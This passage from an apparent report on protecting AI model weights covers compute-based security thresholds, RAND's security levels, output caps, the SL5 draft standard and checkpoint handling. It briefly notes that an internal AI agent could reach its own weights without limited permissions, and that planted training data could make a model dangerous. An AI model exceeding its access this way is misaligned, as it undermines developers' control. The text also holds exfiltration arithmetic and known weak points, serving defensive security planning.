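Better algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold. If developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a threshold meant to track that ability would have to fall by about 65% a year. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall, because society may get better at coping with the same ability. A threshold would also need to fall if more people became willing and able to misuse models.

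Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people learn more about which models are risky. If models above the threshold repeatedly turn out to be safe, even after determined attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, the threshold is too low. Better defences in the outside world can also justify raising it.

Cheaper compute is a weaker reason to change the threshold. It doesn't change what a model of a given size can do, but it brings more and smaller organisations above the threshold. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so more organisations may be able to afford large runs even if prices don't fall. A regulator might raise the threshold to spare smaller organisations the burden, but Heim and Koessler point out that society then accepts more risk.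 Better algorithms also let small organisations train capable models, so they create the same problem for regulators.

A developer setting its own thresholds has no such dilemma, because the burden on other companies doesn't affect how well it should guard its weights. It should lower a threshold when algorithms improve. It should raise one when compute gets cheaper only if that makes theft less attractive, as it might if thieves could easily train a similar model themselves.

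### A review rule

Heim and Koessler thought that the American government should check its threshold at least every couple of months. A developer could follow the same schedule with a written rule like this one, in which the particular numbers are a matter of choice:

- Every two months, and whenever a large run changes, the heads of security and model testing review each step.
- They lower a step at once if a model below it shows an ability that the next level of protection is meant for. The new step is that model's compute divided by the buffer.
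- They raise a step only if at least three models above it have passed tests for dangerous abilities and a reviewer from outside the company agrees. The change applies only to new runs.
- They record the largest known run and the source of the figure.
- If they miss a review, every step falls by 16% until they hold it.

The 16% matches two months of progress at a rate of one halving every eight months. Under the rule, anyone who wants to keep a threshold where it is must justify that choice. The rule makes lowering a step easier than raising it because a theft cannot be undone.

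### An illustrative table

No published scheme now in use assigns a security level to each amount of compute. The EU AI Act has a single threshold for security requirements, and Belfield's proposal tied stricter security to more capable models. At least one early forum proposal combined two compute thresholds with security standards, but most of those standards did not exist yet.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a series of limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The limits would not set a level of protection against theft.

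A developer can draft a table of thresholds from RAND's attacker budgets. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP of pre-training costs about $14 million. Suppose the developer decides to stop a grade of attacker once stealing the model would save that attacker ten times its budget. That point comes at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a crime syndicate with $1 million and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for a standard state operation with $10 million. Rounding up to the next power of ten gives thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

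The table is an illustration, and no company or government uses it. It applies to general-purpose models whose developer plans to keep the weights private.

| Planned training compute | Security level from the first day | Attacker added at this level, with budget | Cost of compute at the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 FLOP | SL1 | Amateurs, up to $1,000 | None |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | SL2 | Professional opportunists, up to $10,000 | $140,000 |
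| 10^25 to 10^26 | SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, up to $1 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, up to $10 million | $140 million |
| Above 10^27 | At least SL4, with SL5 as the goal | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, up to $1 billion | $1.4 billion |

Training a model with less than 10^23 FLOP costs so little that few people would bother to steal the model, and most such models are too weak to do much harm. Basic protection is enough unless tests or the training data suggest otherwise.

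Between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the weights are worth something to an opportunist, but the EU doesn't presume that the model poses a systemic risk. Meta's LLaMA, at 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been in this row. SL2 isn't designed to stop someone with legitimate access, like the person who leaked LLaMA, so a developer worried about insiders would need more than SL2.

SL3 starts at 10^25, where the EU's security duty also begins. Requiring SL4 for every run in this row would be safer but would impose its costs on the developers of dozens of models, some of them far behind the frontier. Tests can identify the models that need more than SL3.

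The step to SL4 is the hardest to justify. In the example above, the stricter measures were worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous model exceeded 20%. A chance that high is plausible for a run above 10^26 FLOP, because companies have produced some of the most capable models with less compute. But companies might need a government's help to reach SL4. The option to relax security after testing would also save the most money at this level.

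For the top row, the budget rule alone would put the threshold near 10^28. The table lowers it to 10^27 as a buffer, because people have little or no experience with models of that size and later post-training could add untested abilities. SL5 may still be unachievable, so the row sets SL4 as a minimum. Meeting that minimum wouldn't by itself make it safe to start such a run.

The budget rule has weaknesses. It counts only the compute a thief would save, but someone who wants to cause harm may not care about savings, and a state that reuses its tools pays less than its full budget. The factor of ten is also arbitrary. With a factor of three, SL4 would start at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and with a factor of thirty, it would start at about 2 × 10^26 and the invented run would need only SL3. The rule also moves the thresholds in the wrong direction when algorithms improve, because a thief could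 then train a similar model for less and the thresholds would rise. The review rule has to correct for this.

With the factor of ten, the hypothetical run needs SL4 from the first day because its planned total of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP is above the threshold.

### When a run crosses a step midway

The developer should choose the level from the run's planned total compute, not the compute used so far. Otherwise, the hypothetical run would begin at SL1 and need an upgrade to SL2 on its first day, to SL3 on day 11 and to SL4 during post-training. An intruder who gained access in the first week could still have it when the weights became valuable.

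A run can still cross a threshold unexpectedly if the plan changes. Suppose the developer had first planned only 30 trillion tokens and post-training that added 5% to the compute. The total would have been about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9.8 × 10^25 with the margin, so the run would have started at SL3. On day 60, the developer decides to use the full 40 trillion tokens and do much more reinforcement learning. The run will now pass 10^26 FLOP on about day 117, some 17 days into post-training.

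The new level applies from the day the plan changes, so the developer has to start the upgrade on day 60 and has at most 57 days to finish. If the upgrade isn't ready by then, the developer should stop training before the run reaches the threshold, store the weights offline and use the chips for other work. It also has to check its systems for intruders before it relies on the new protections, and to move or delete the checkpoints it saved under the old ones.

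The weights will be almost the same on day 118 as on day 116, so day 117 is only a deadline for the security upgrade. By day 100 the developer will have a complete pre-trained model, and a thief with enough chips could do the remaining post-training. The developer should finish the upgrade by day 90 if it can.

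## What each security level requires

Under the illustrative table, the invented run needs SL4 from its first day. Its developer also has to meet SL1 to SL3, because each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks. They are experts' estimates of the minimum each level needs, and RAND does not offer them as a standard for certifying companies. A developer can replace one measure with another that works as well, but extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, better software won't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

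Some requirements tighten from level to level:

| Requirement | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights may be | Mostly in the cloud | Company servers | A few central locations | Isolated systems | A fully isolated network or sealed devices |
| Deadline for updating staff devices | 2 weeks | 7 days | 2 days for critical updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Security team | One person may be enough | A team on call at all times | At least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | As SL4 |
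| Independent layers of defence | No set number | No set number | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Example of a cap on data leaving | None | None | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, on some interfaces | 5% a year, on all connections together | Also 50 GB a month from the isolated network |

### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

SL1 should stop amateurs. The developer encrypts the weights, limits access to the groups of employees who need it, logs who opens the files, and requires a second proof of identity at login. Much of this comes with standard cloud services. RAND advises companies at this level to use established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than to fix them.

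At SL1, a copy of the weights may be on someone's laptop, and the company trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices. RAND considers this level adequate only against the most trivial attackers.

SL2 should stop professional opportunists. The main change is that the developer keeps the weights only on servers. It stores the encryption keys in a separate management system, so a copy of the encrypted file is useless without the key. Employees log in with a small physical device because passwords are much easier to steal through a fake login page. The developer records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit, and an outside firm tries to break in before the developer treats the system as secure.

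RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a practical guide, recommends several of the same basics, including storing weights only on servers and granting access according to a person's role. Its full list of controls also includes a central inventory of models and regular checks of the weights with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if someone alters even one weight. These checks can reveal tampering but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change the original. The guide also recommends regular backups. Each backup is a complete copy of the model, so it belongs in the inventory and needs the same protection as the original.

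SL2 does little against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at this level. SL2 allows the whole development team to have access to the weights. It also allows researchers to copy them to other servers on the company's network without anyone keeping track, as long as each copy meets the SL2 rules.

### SL3: fewer copies and narrower access

SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. RAND assumes these attackers have some advantage the developer didn't expect. They may work for the company, know of an unfixed flaw, or have studied the system longer than the people who built it. The developer responds by reducing the number of places and people the weights could leak from.

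The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers can't make further copies. It doesn't use the machines that hold the weights or their keys for less secure work, or share those machines with other companies.

Even authorised employees can no longer open the weights as a file. They work through a narrow interface, for which RAND suggests three designs:

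- **Approved functions.** The security team approves a small set of operations. Customers can send text and receive text. A researcher doing reinforcement learning can pass data through the model and send corrections back without ever seeing the weights.
- **Slow output.** Researchers can run any code they like on the server that holds the weights, but results leave it very slowly.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, and guards make sure that no phones or storage devices enter or leave.

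The approved functions need careful review, because someone could extract all the weights through a function that returns only one per call. Many popular tools for debugging and studying how models work give full access to the weights, so they fit none of the three designs. A developer that uses such tools during training has to rewrite them or move the work into the isolated room.

RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the slow-output interface, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. Experts disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make the dispute less important because they let people do more of their work without being able to copy the weights.

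SL3 also requires multi-party approval. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy of the weights. Nevo's example of employees who are each 98% trustworthy shows how much this can help. If any one of 20 people could copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one would leak them is about 33%. If a leak takes two dishonest people, the chance is:

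1 − 0.98^20 − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19 ≈ 6%

The true figure could be lower, because two dishonest employees might never find each other, or higher, because one of them might trick an honest colleague or steal that colleague's login. The approval rule also fails if the software has an emergency override that one person can use alone.

Under an insider-threat programme, the developer checks the background of everyone it hires and screens people with access to the weights every six months. It tells them that it monitors what they do with the weights, which may deter some thefts, and trains all staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting can help, but most of the thieves in the study gave no sign that anyone noticed, and many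 honest people sometimes behave oddly too.

Finally, SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should keep the weights safe even if the other fails completely. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights and cap the speed of every connection out of the servers. An intruder who obtained the key would still be limited by the cap. Testers attack each layer separately, and the developer treats the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system.

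Suppose, for illustration, that a determined attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one layer. If the layers are independent, the attacker has a 1% chance of defeating two, a 0.01% chance of defeating four and a one in 100 million chance of defeating eight. In practice, layers often share a weakness, such as the same operating system or the same administrator. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw defeats every layer, adding more layers can't bring the risk below 1%.

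SL3 still relies heavily on software to enforce its rules, so an attacker who can break that software may be able to get around the narrow interfaces. SL3 requires the developer to cap output only where researchers can run their own code.

### How slowly the weights can leave

An output-rate limit works because the weights are much larger than most of the data that needs to leave a training system. A slow connection can carry progress reports every day but would take years to carry the model. To find out how long a thief would need, the developer divides the size of the weights by the speed of the connection:

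time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

The hypothetical model's 4 terabytes of weights come to 3.2 × 10^13 bits. Copying them takes 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. It takes about a year at 1 megabit per second and about ten years at 100 kilobits per second.

A thief could manage with much less data. RAND points out that models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink this one to 1 terabyte. In a mixture of experts, even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the 4-bit version is only 250 gigabytes.

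| Connection speed | All 4 TB | 4-bit version, 1 TB | A quarter of the 4-bit version, 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 9 hours | 2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 1 year | 3 months | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 10 years | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 10 kilobits per second | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

The limit therefore needs a margin. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, and preferably more. For the invented model, a factor of ten gives a limit of 400 gigabytes. That is too high, because the two shortcuts together already shrink the model sixteenfold. A factor of 40 gives 100 gigabytes, which leaves some room for better compression.

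The cap on outgoing data depends on which figure the developer uses for the size of the weights. RAND's example for SL4 lets data equal to 5% of that size leave each year. If the developer uses the full 4 terabytes, the cap is 200 gigabytes a year, and a thief could steal the 250-gigabyte version in 15 months. If it uses 100 gigabytes, the cap is 5 gigabytes a year, or about 1,300 bits per second, and the same theft would take 50 years.

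Two of RAND's example limits for SL3 conflict for a model of this size. One is a yearly cap of less than 1% of the weights, or 40 gigabytes. The other allows each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts, so 50 researchers could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 15% of the model. Staying within 40 gigabytes would limit each researcher to about 67 megabytes a month. This would still be enough for reading results, since RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or roughly 8 megabytes in a month of eight-hour working days. Pictures and large tables of data would use up the quota much faster.

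The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still not stop thieves. The answer depends partly on what the system does. At about four bytes of text per token, a connection of 100 kilobits per second can carry some 3,000 tokens per second. But a popular service that generated a trillion tokens a day (an invented figure) would send out 4 terabytes of text, as much data as the whole model, so no cap on total output could distinguish theft from ordinary use.

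A training run has no customers, so it can meet a strict cap on outgoing data much more easily. Under the 5-gigabyte cap, the invented run could send out about 14 megabytes a day. That is plenty for summaries of the model's progress, but only about 500 bytes a day for each of the 28,000 chips, so engineers would have to store and analyse detailed fault records inside the protected system. When training ends, the developer has to copy the weights to the servers that will run the model, and this copy would be approved separately.

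The cap has to apply to the total across all connections, or a thief could take a different part of the model through each one. It doesn't limit copying to removable disks, so the developer still has to control what people carry in and out.

### SL4: limits built into hardware

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. RAND assumes that these attackers know of many software flaws that the public doesn't, so the developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose computers at the most important points and has to build the critical limits into hardware.

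The developer keeps the weights in isolated storage with only a few tightly defined connections to the outside. The boundary around this storage can enclose a single device or a whole data centre. In the hypothetical run, thousands of chips have to exchange data at very high speed, so the boundary would go around the entire training cluster, leaving the company's offices outside. Data would move quickly within the cluster but very slowly across the boundary.

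Every connection across the boundary passes through simple, specialised hardware that accepts only a small set of requests and can't run other programs. The developer also limits the output rate physically, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster. Activity logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't erase them. Any change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours for review, so someone who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet these requirements.

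Isolation still leaves the weights readable inside the machines. Encryption protects them in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Someone who controls the computer might then read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a sealed area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment.

The sealed area creates an encryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the developer has checked and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the model's answer. The hardware can also prove to another computer which code it is running, a process called attestation. In their description of confidential computing for running AI models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly list hardware isolation and attestation among the guarantees that a service provider needs.

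Training is harder to isolate than answering questions, because the chips must also update the weights, exchange data with one another and save checkpoints. The developer needs to encrypt the data on each of these paths. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use on AI chips. It also did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

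At SL4, neither one person nor two people together can enter the protected area without further approval, and nobody may bring in a phone or laptop. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a programme comparable to the one the US government uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. The company checks its investors for anyone who might press it to weaken its defences, and the security team can veto product decisions. Measures that reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial among the experts.

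Chips and network cards are a weak point at SL4. RAND wants the developer to have the code in all its hardware audited, but notes a particularly large gap for these components. SL4 also protects against only the simplest kinds of eavesdropping on the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. A state that made the theft a top priority could exploit either weakness.

### SL5: almost no way out

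SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND describes two ways to store the weights, one of which is on a network with no outside connection. Data leaves that network rarely, after several people have reviewed it, on media that can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month.

At that rate, a thief could take 250 gigabytes of the hypothetical model in five months, so the monthly cap isn't enough. The reviewers also have to recognise theft attempts, even when the data is disguised. They are more likely to succeed if they approve only a few small transfers.

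RAND's alternative is a sealed device that holds the weights and lets people run or fine-tune the model but never releases the weights. Companies already use such devices, called hardware security modules, to guard small cryptographic keys, but RAND knew of none that could hold an AI model. RAND expected developers to train models and do much of their research on the isolated network, and to use the sealed devices for models in everyday service.

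Both designs need armed guards, frequent equipment inspections and a rule that nobody works with the system alone. The developer also protects senior officials and people with sensitive access from threats and extortion. The developer keeps no backup method for recovering a lost encryption key, because an attacker could use it too. Security takes priority over keeping the system running. If a fault stopped the hypothetical run, engineers could not connect an outside device to find the cause, even though idle chips cost about $1.3 million a day.

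In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that, for one part of the problem, running finished models, companies can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology. The proposed design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

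These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A training run's software changes much more often, and engineers have to repair thousands of chips. The proposal is good evidence that a developer could protect a finished model at SL5, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a frontier model under the same conditions.

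### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls.

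In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to RAND's highest grade, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. They have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect it to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This makes strict isolation more practical, because the model doesn't have to serve the public from inside the protected network.

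That network has no outside connections. It can link several buildings, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. Inside the network, the company keeps its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site and contains all the systems that need direct access to the weights, including the training systems.

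Only software that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Research agents can try out new code in sandboxes with few permissions elsewhere on the protected network. A physical cap limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks. To stay under the cap, the company could remove a model's working notes before sending out its answers. It could also have the model send out only a plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

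The buildings meet the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They have double-door entrances that stop one person from following another inside, and metal shielding that blocks electromagnetic signals. They contain no wireless equipment. In the enclaves, each rack of computers also needs a shielded case that reduces these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

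Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips themselves to protect the weights, even if an attacker controls the computer the chips are attached to. Each chip must be able to block that computer from its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, prove its identity, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Existing chips don't meet all of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some of these protections, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

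An attacker might combine several harmless operations into one that leaks data, so checking each piece of code separately isn't enough. A chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or the company could merge them into larger blocks and check each block as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method will work for everything researchers need to do.

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a detailed background disclosure, and people in the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level can enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. One of them must also take part in approving any operation on the weights.

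The company also has to screen incoming data, because someone could plant material in it that makes a model behave dangerously. Software checks everything, and people review what it flags. The invented run uses 40 trillion tokens. If the software flagged only one in 100,000, people would have to read 400 million tokens, or about 300 million words. At 250 words a minute, that would take one person 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The draft allows the company to review only a sample, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method can reliably detect material planted by a skilled attacker.

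They leave several other important questions open:

- how low the cap on data leaving an enclave should be
- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help
- how to screen people from other countries, and how much monitoring state privacy laws allow
- whether any long-distance connection can withstand these attackers, which also affects training across several sites
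- whether suitable chips will be available in time
- whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings

The missing cap on the rate of outbound data is a serious gap, because the draft relies on it to keep the weights from being stolen if every other protection fails. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. As small models become more capable, a developer may need to protect one that is only a few gigabytes. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief could copy 4 gigabytes in less than four days.

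### Thefts that leave the weights in place

Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't stop a rival from using distillation to copy some of the finished model's abilities. SL3 requires the developer to watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and block suspicious accounts. RAND considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures. The risk of distillation is small during training, when outsiders can't use the model.

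Research know-how is exposed from the start of the run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate five-level scale for protecting it, which adds to the measures for the weights. A developer could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights. Protecting the weights also protects some of the know-how, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

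The main way to protect know-how is to divide it up, so that fewer people and computers have all of it. At the highest levels, a company might also restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting the weights does.

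## Having the protections ready before, during and after training

The hypothetical run needs SL4 on its first day, but its developer gets a final estimate of the run's compute only a week or two beforehand. Nobody can build a shielded data centre or recruit a hundred security staff in that time. The developer therefore has to plan backwards from the first day and begin the slowest work before it knows exactly which run the work is for.

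### What takes years

Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first draft of their SL5 standard to protections that companies can't add at short notice. The choice of site, for example, affects how many fences and checkpoints can surround the protected rooms, and builders should install electromagnetic shielding during construction. Offices may need the same work, because the draft lets staff in a city such as San Francisco connect to the protected network only from rooms that meet its building rules. Companies will probably want such offices. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert.

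Security features in chips also take years, because a chip maker has to include them before it finalises a design for manufacture. A buyer who asks later has to wait for another generation. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to require the features in their purchase contracts and test a sample of chips on arrival. One company may have little influence over the few suppliers, so a shared list of demands could help. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, published one for data-centre devices in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

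RAND says the security team for SL4 should include at least ten people with hands-on experience of state-level attacks, and few such people are looking for work at any one time. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow a way to vet staff in the AI industry, which also employs many engineers who aren't US citizens. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict SL4 review because it depends on so much outside code. Securing or replacing that software would take a great deal of work and could cause a similar delay.

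Because of these lead times, a company has to guess how large its future runs will be. Suppose a building takes two and a half years (an invented figure) and the company's compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. If its largest run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP when construction starts, it will be planning runs of about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP when the building opens. Under the illustrative table of thresholds, it would need SL3 at the start and at least SL4, with SL5 as the goal, at the end.

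RAND generally recommends getting one security level working well before investing in the next. But if a company must climb several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to start the slow measures from the higher levels alongside the basic ones.

### What six months' notice can achieve

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able by 2028 or 2029 to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, but it could postpone the most disruptive measures, such as cutting the network off from the outside world, until a model needed them.

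Even if a company can switch on SL5 in six months, that is too slow if it starts only when training begins. On the invented run's schedule, pre-training would end on day 100, but SL5 wouldn't be in place until around day 183. The complete pre-trained weights would spend almost three months under weaker protection. A company that hadn't prepared the buildings and chips would finish the run years before it reached SL5.

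The task force's goal is six months, and no company has shown that it can meet it. A cautious developer would therefore rehearse part of the switch, for example by disconnecting one small cluster and having a research team work in it for a month. This would show which tools and habits depend on an outside connection.

### The approval gate

Shortly before launch, the developer needs to decide formally whether the run may start. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service. A person should also approve the start of a large run, since the developer will soon have weights that it can't recover if someone takes them.

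No law or standard prescribes this gate in detail, but a workable version would need three signatures. The head of training signs the compute estimate. The head of security signs that the protections work and can refuse alone. A senior executive who isn't responsible for the launch date makes the final decision. They should have the following in front of them:

- the itemised compute estimate with its 30% margin, including any extension the team is already considering
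- a dated test of each protection, carried out by someone who didn't install it
- a list of everyone who can reach the weights and every place that will store them
- the cloud provider's written confirmation that its own measures work
- every exception, with the person responsible, a substitute protection and an end date
- the EU notification and the published California framework

The days before launch are also the safest time to test the defences, because there are no weights to lose. The developer can fill a 4-terabyte file with random numbers, put it where the weights will go and ask testers with ordinary employee logins to get it out. RAND's SL4 measures include software that keeps trying to send data out and people who search for routes the software would miss. Under the invented model's yearly cap of 5 gigabytes, no more than about 14 megabytes should leave over the network in a day.

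If a protection is missing, the simplest answer is to wait until it is in place. Idle chips cost the hypothetical developer about $1.3 million a day, but it can avoid much of that loss by keeping smaller jobs ready to run on them in the meantime.

The developer could also choose a smaller run. To stay below 10^26 FLOP even if its estimate is 30% too low, it would have to cut the planned total to about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With post-training still adding 30%, it could use about 24 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. The run would then need SL3, and any later extension would have to pass the gate again.

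The developer could also move the run to a site where the protections are already in place, if it can rent enough chips there. The new site needs its own tests, because tests at the first site did not cover the locks, staff or network at the new one.

Some protections can safely come later. For example, the developer doesn't need defences against customers copying the model through its answers until it has customers. But the developer shouldn't postpone a protection just because the weights are worth little in the first week. If hardware for limiting output arrives late, the developer could disconnect the cluster completely and have reviewers approve small disks of results, but extra guards at the door wouldn't be a substitute for the hardware.

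### Checkpoints during training

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers need checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint lets developers recover a long run but is also a portable copy of the model. It finds that existing security standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering, and recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

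A checkpoint for resuming training is larger than the model because it also holds the training algorithm's running averages. With common settings, it takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 28 terabytes for the invented model, but a thief needs to copy only the 4 terabytes of weights.

The number of copies depends on a setting that an engineer might choose without consulting the security team. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, keeps the last 24 and also keeps one from each day, it will have about 120 by the end of pre-training. If it keeps the last six and one from every tenth day, it will have 16. Better recovery methods can reduce the number further. Guo and Tomlinson describe one in which the surviving machines repeat only the lost part of a training step, so the developer doesn't have to return to a checkpoint after every fault.

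The developer should protect early and late checkpoints in the same way, because the storage system that holds the checkpoint from day 5 will also hold the one from day 95.

### Research and internal use

RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and use on another organisation's own computers. The model's exposure usually increases in that order.

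Research creates more copies to protect, because every team that fine-tunes the model produces a new version that is as useful to a thief as the original. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which wouldn't meet even SL2. Under SL3, nobody has permanent access and researchers have to renew their permissions periodically, which helps only if someone checks whether each researcher still needs access.

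Internal use of a model often starts before release and can involve thousands of employees. Most of them need only the model's answers, so using it shouldn't give them access to the weights. The model may also work as an agent, and if it helps run the training cluster, it could reach its own weights unless the developer gives it fewer permissions than the engineer it assists.

### Customer service and deletion

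A public service needs many more copies. The invented model fits on 64 chips, so the developer could run 437 copies if it used all 28,000 chips to serve customers. It might spread the copies over many data centres to answer customers quickly. A thief needs only one copy, so the security of the least protected data centre matters more than the average. RAND warns that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection.

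A tight output cap is also impractical for a popular service, so the developer has to rely more on software that can only receive and return text, and on hardware that keeps the weights sealed. For a model trained on a fully isolated network, RAND would let the weights leave only inside a sealed, purpose-built device. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep serving customers at SL5.

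Letting customers run the model on their own computers is even riskier, because the customers' employees can leak it, as happened with Mistral's Miqu. RAND's SL4 bars third parties from any access to the weights, so a developer at that level would have to refuse such customers or supply the model in a sealed device.

Old copies remain a security risk until someone deletes them. The quickest way to delete an encrypted copy is to destroy its key, but this works only if nobody has kept a backup of the key or an unencrypted version. A chip's memory also needs to be properly cleared after a job. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer may otherwise be able to read what remains. When the invented run ends, its developer might keep two copies each of the pre-trained and final models and delete every other checkpoint within a week.

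### Why isolation conflicts with training across several sites

Companies split a training run across data centres when one site can't supply enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together. They warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic on such connections.

In the usual method, each site holds a full copy of the model, processes different data and exchanges proposed weight changes with the other sites. Suppose the invented run used two sites and updated the weights after every 100 million tokens. It would make 400,000 updates in 100 days, or one about every 22 seconds. At two bytes per weight, each site would send 4 terabytes per update, at about 1.5 terabits per second. That is more than a billion times the model's output cap of about 1,300 bits per second. An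 intruder who could use the connection freely could copy the whole model in about 22 seconds.

The developer could treat both sites as one protected area and encrypt the link between them. The boundary then includes a long cable that outsiders can reach, and the cap no longer limits what crosses that cable. Thiergart and colleagues don't accept this for the most sensitive models, because they aren't sure any encryption equipment would keep out the strongest states. Their draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites, which they acknowledge may make training across sites infeasible.

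They mention one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which the sites exchange their changes to the weights once a day on encrypted disks. Over the invented run's 120 days of post-training, two sites would need 240 deliveries, each as large as the model, so guards couldn't tell from a delivery's size whether it contained changes or the weights themselves. Sending only the text of the model's attempts would also exceed the cap, because 7 to 9 trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 28 to 36 terabytes.

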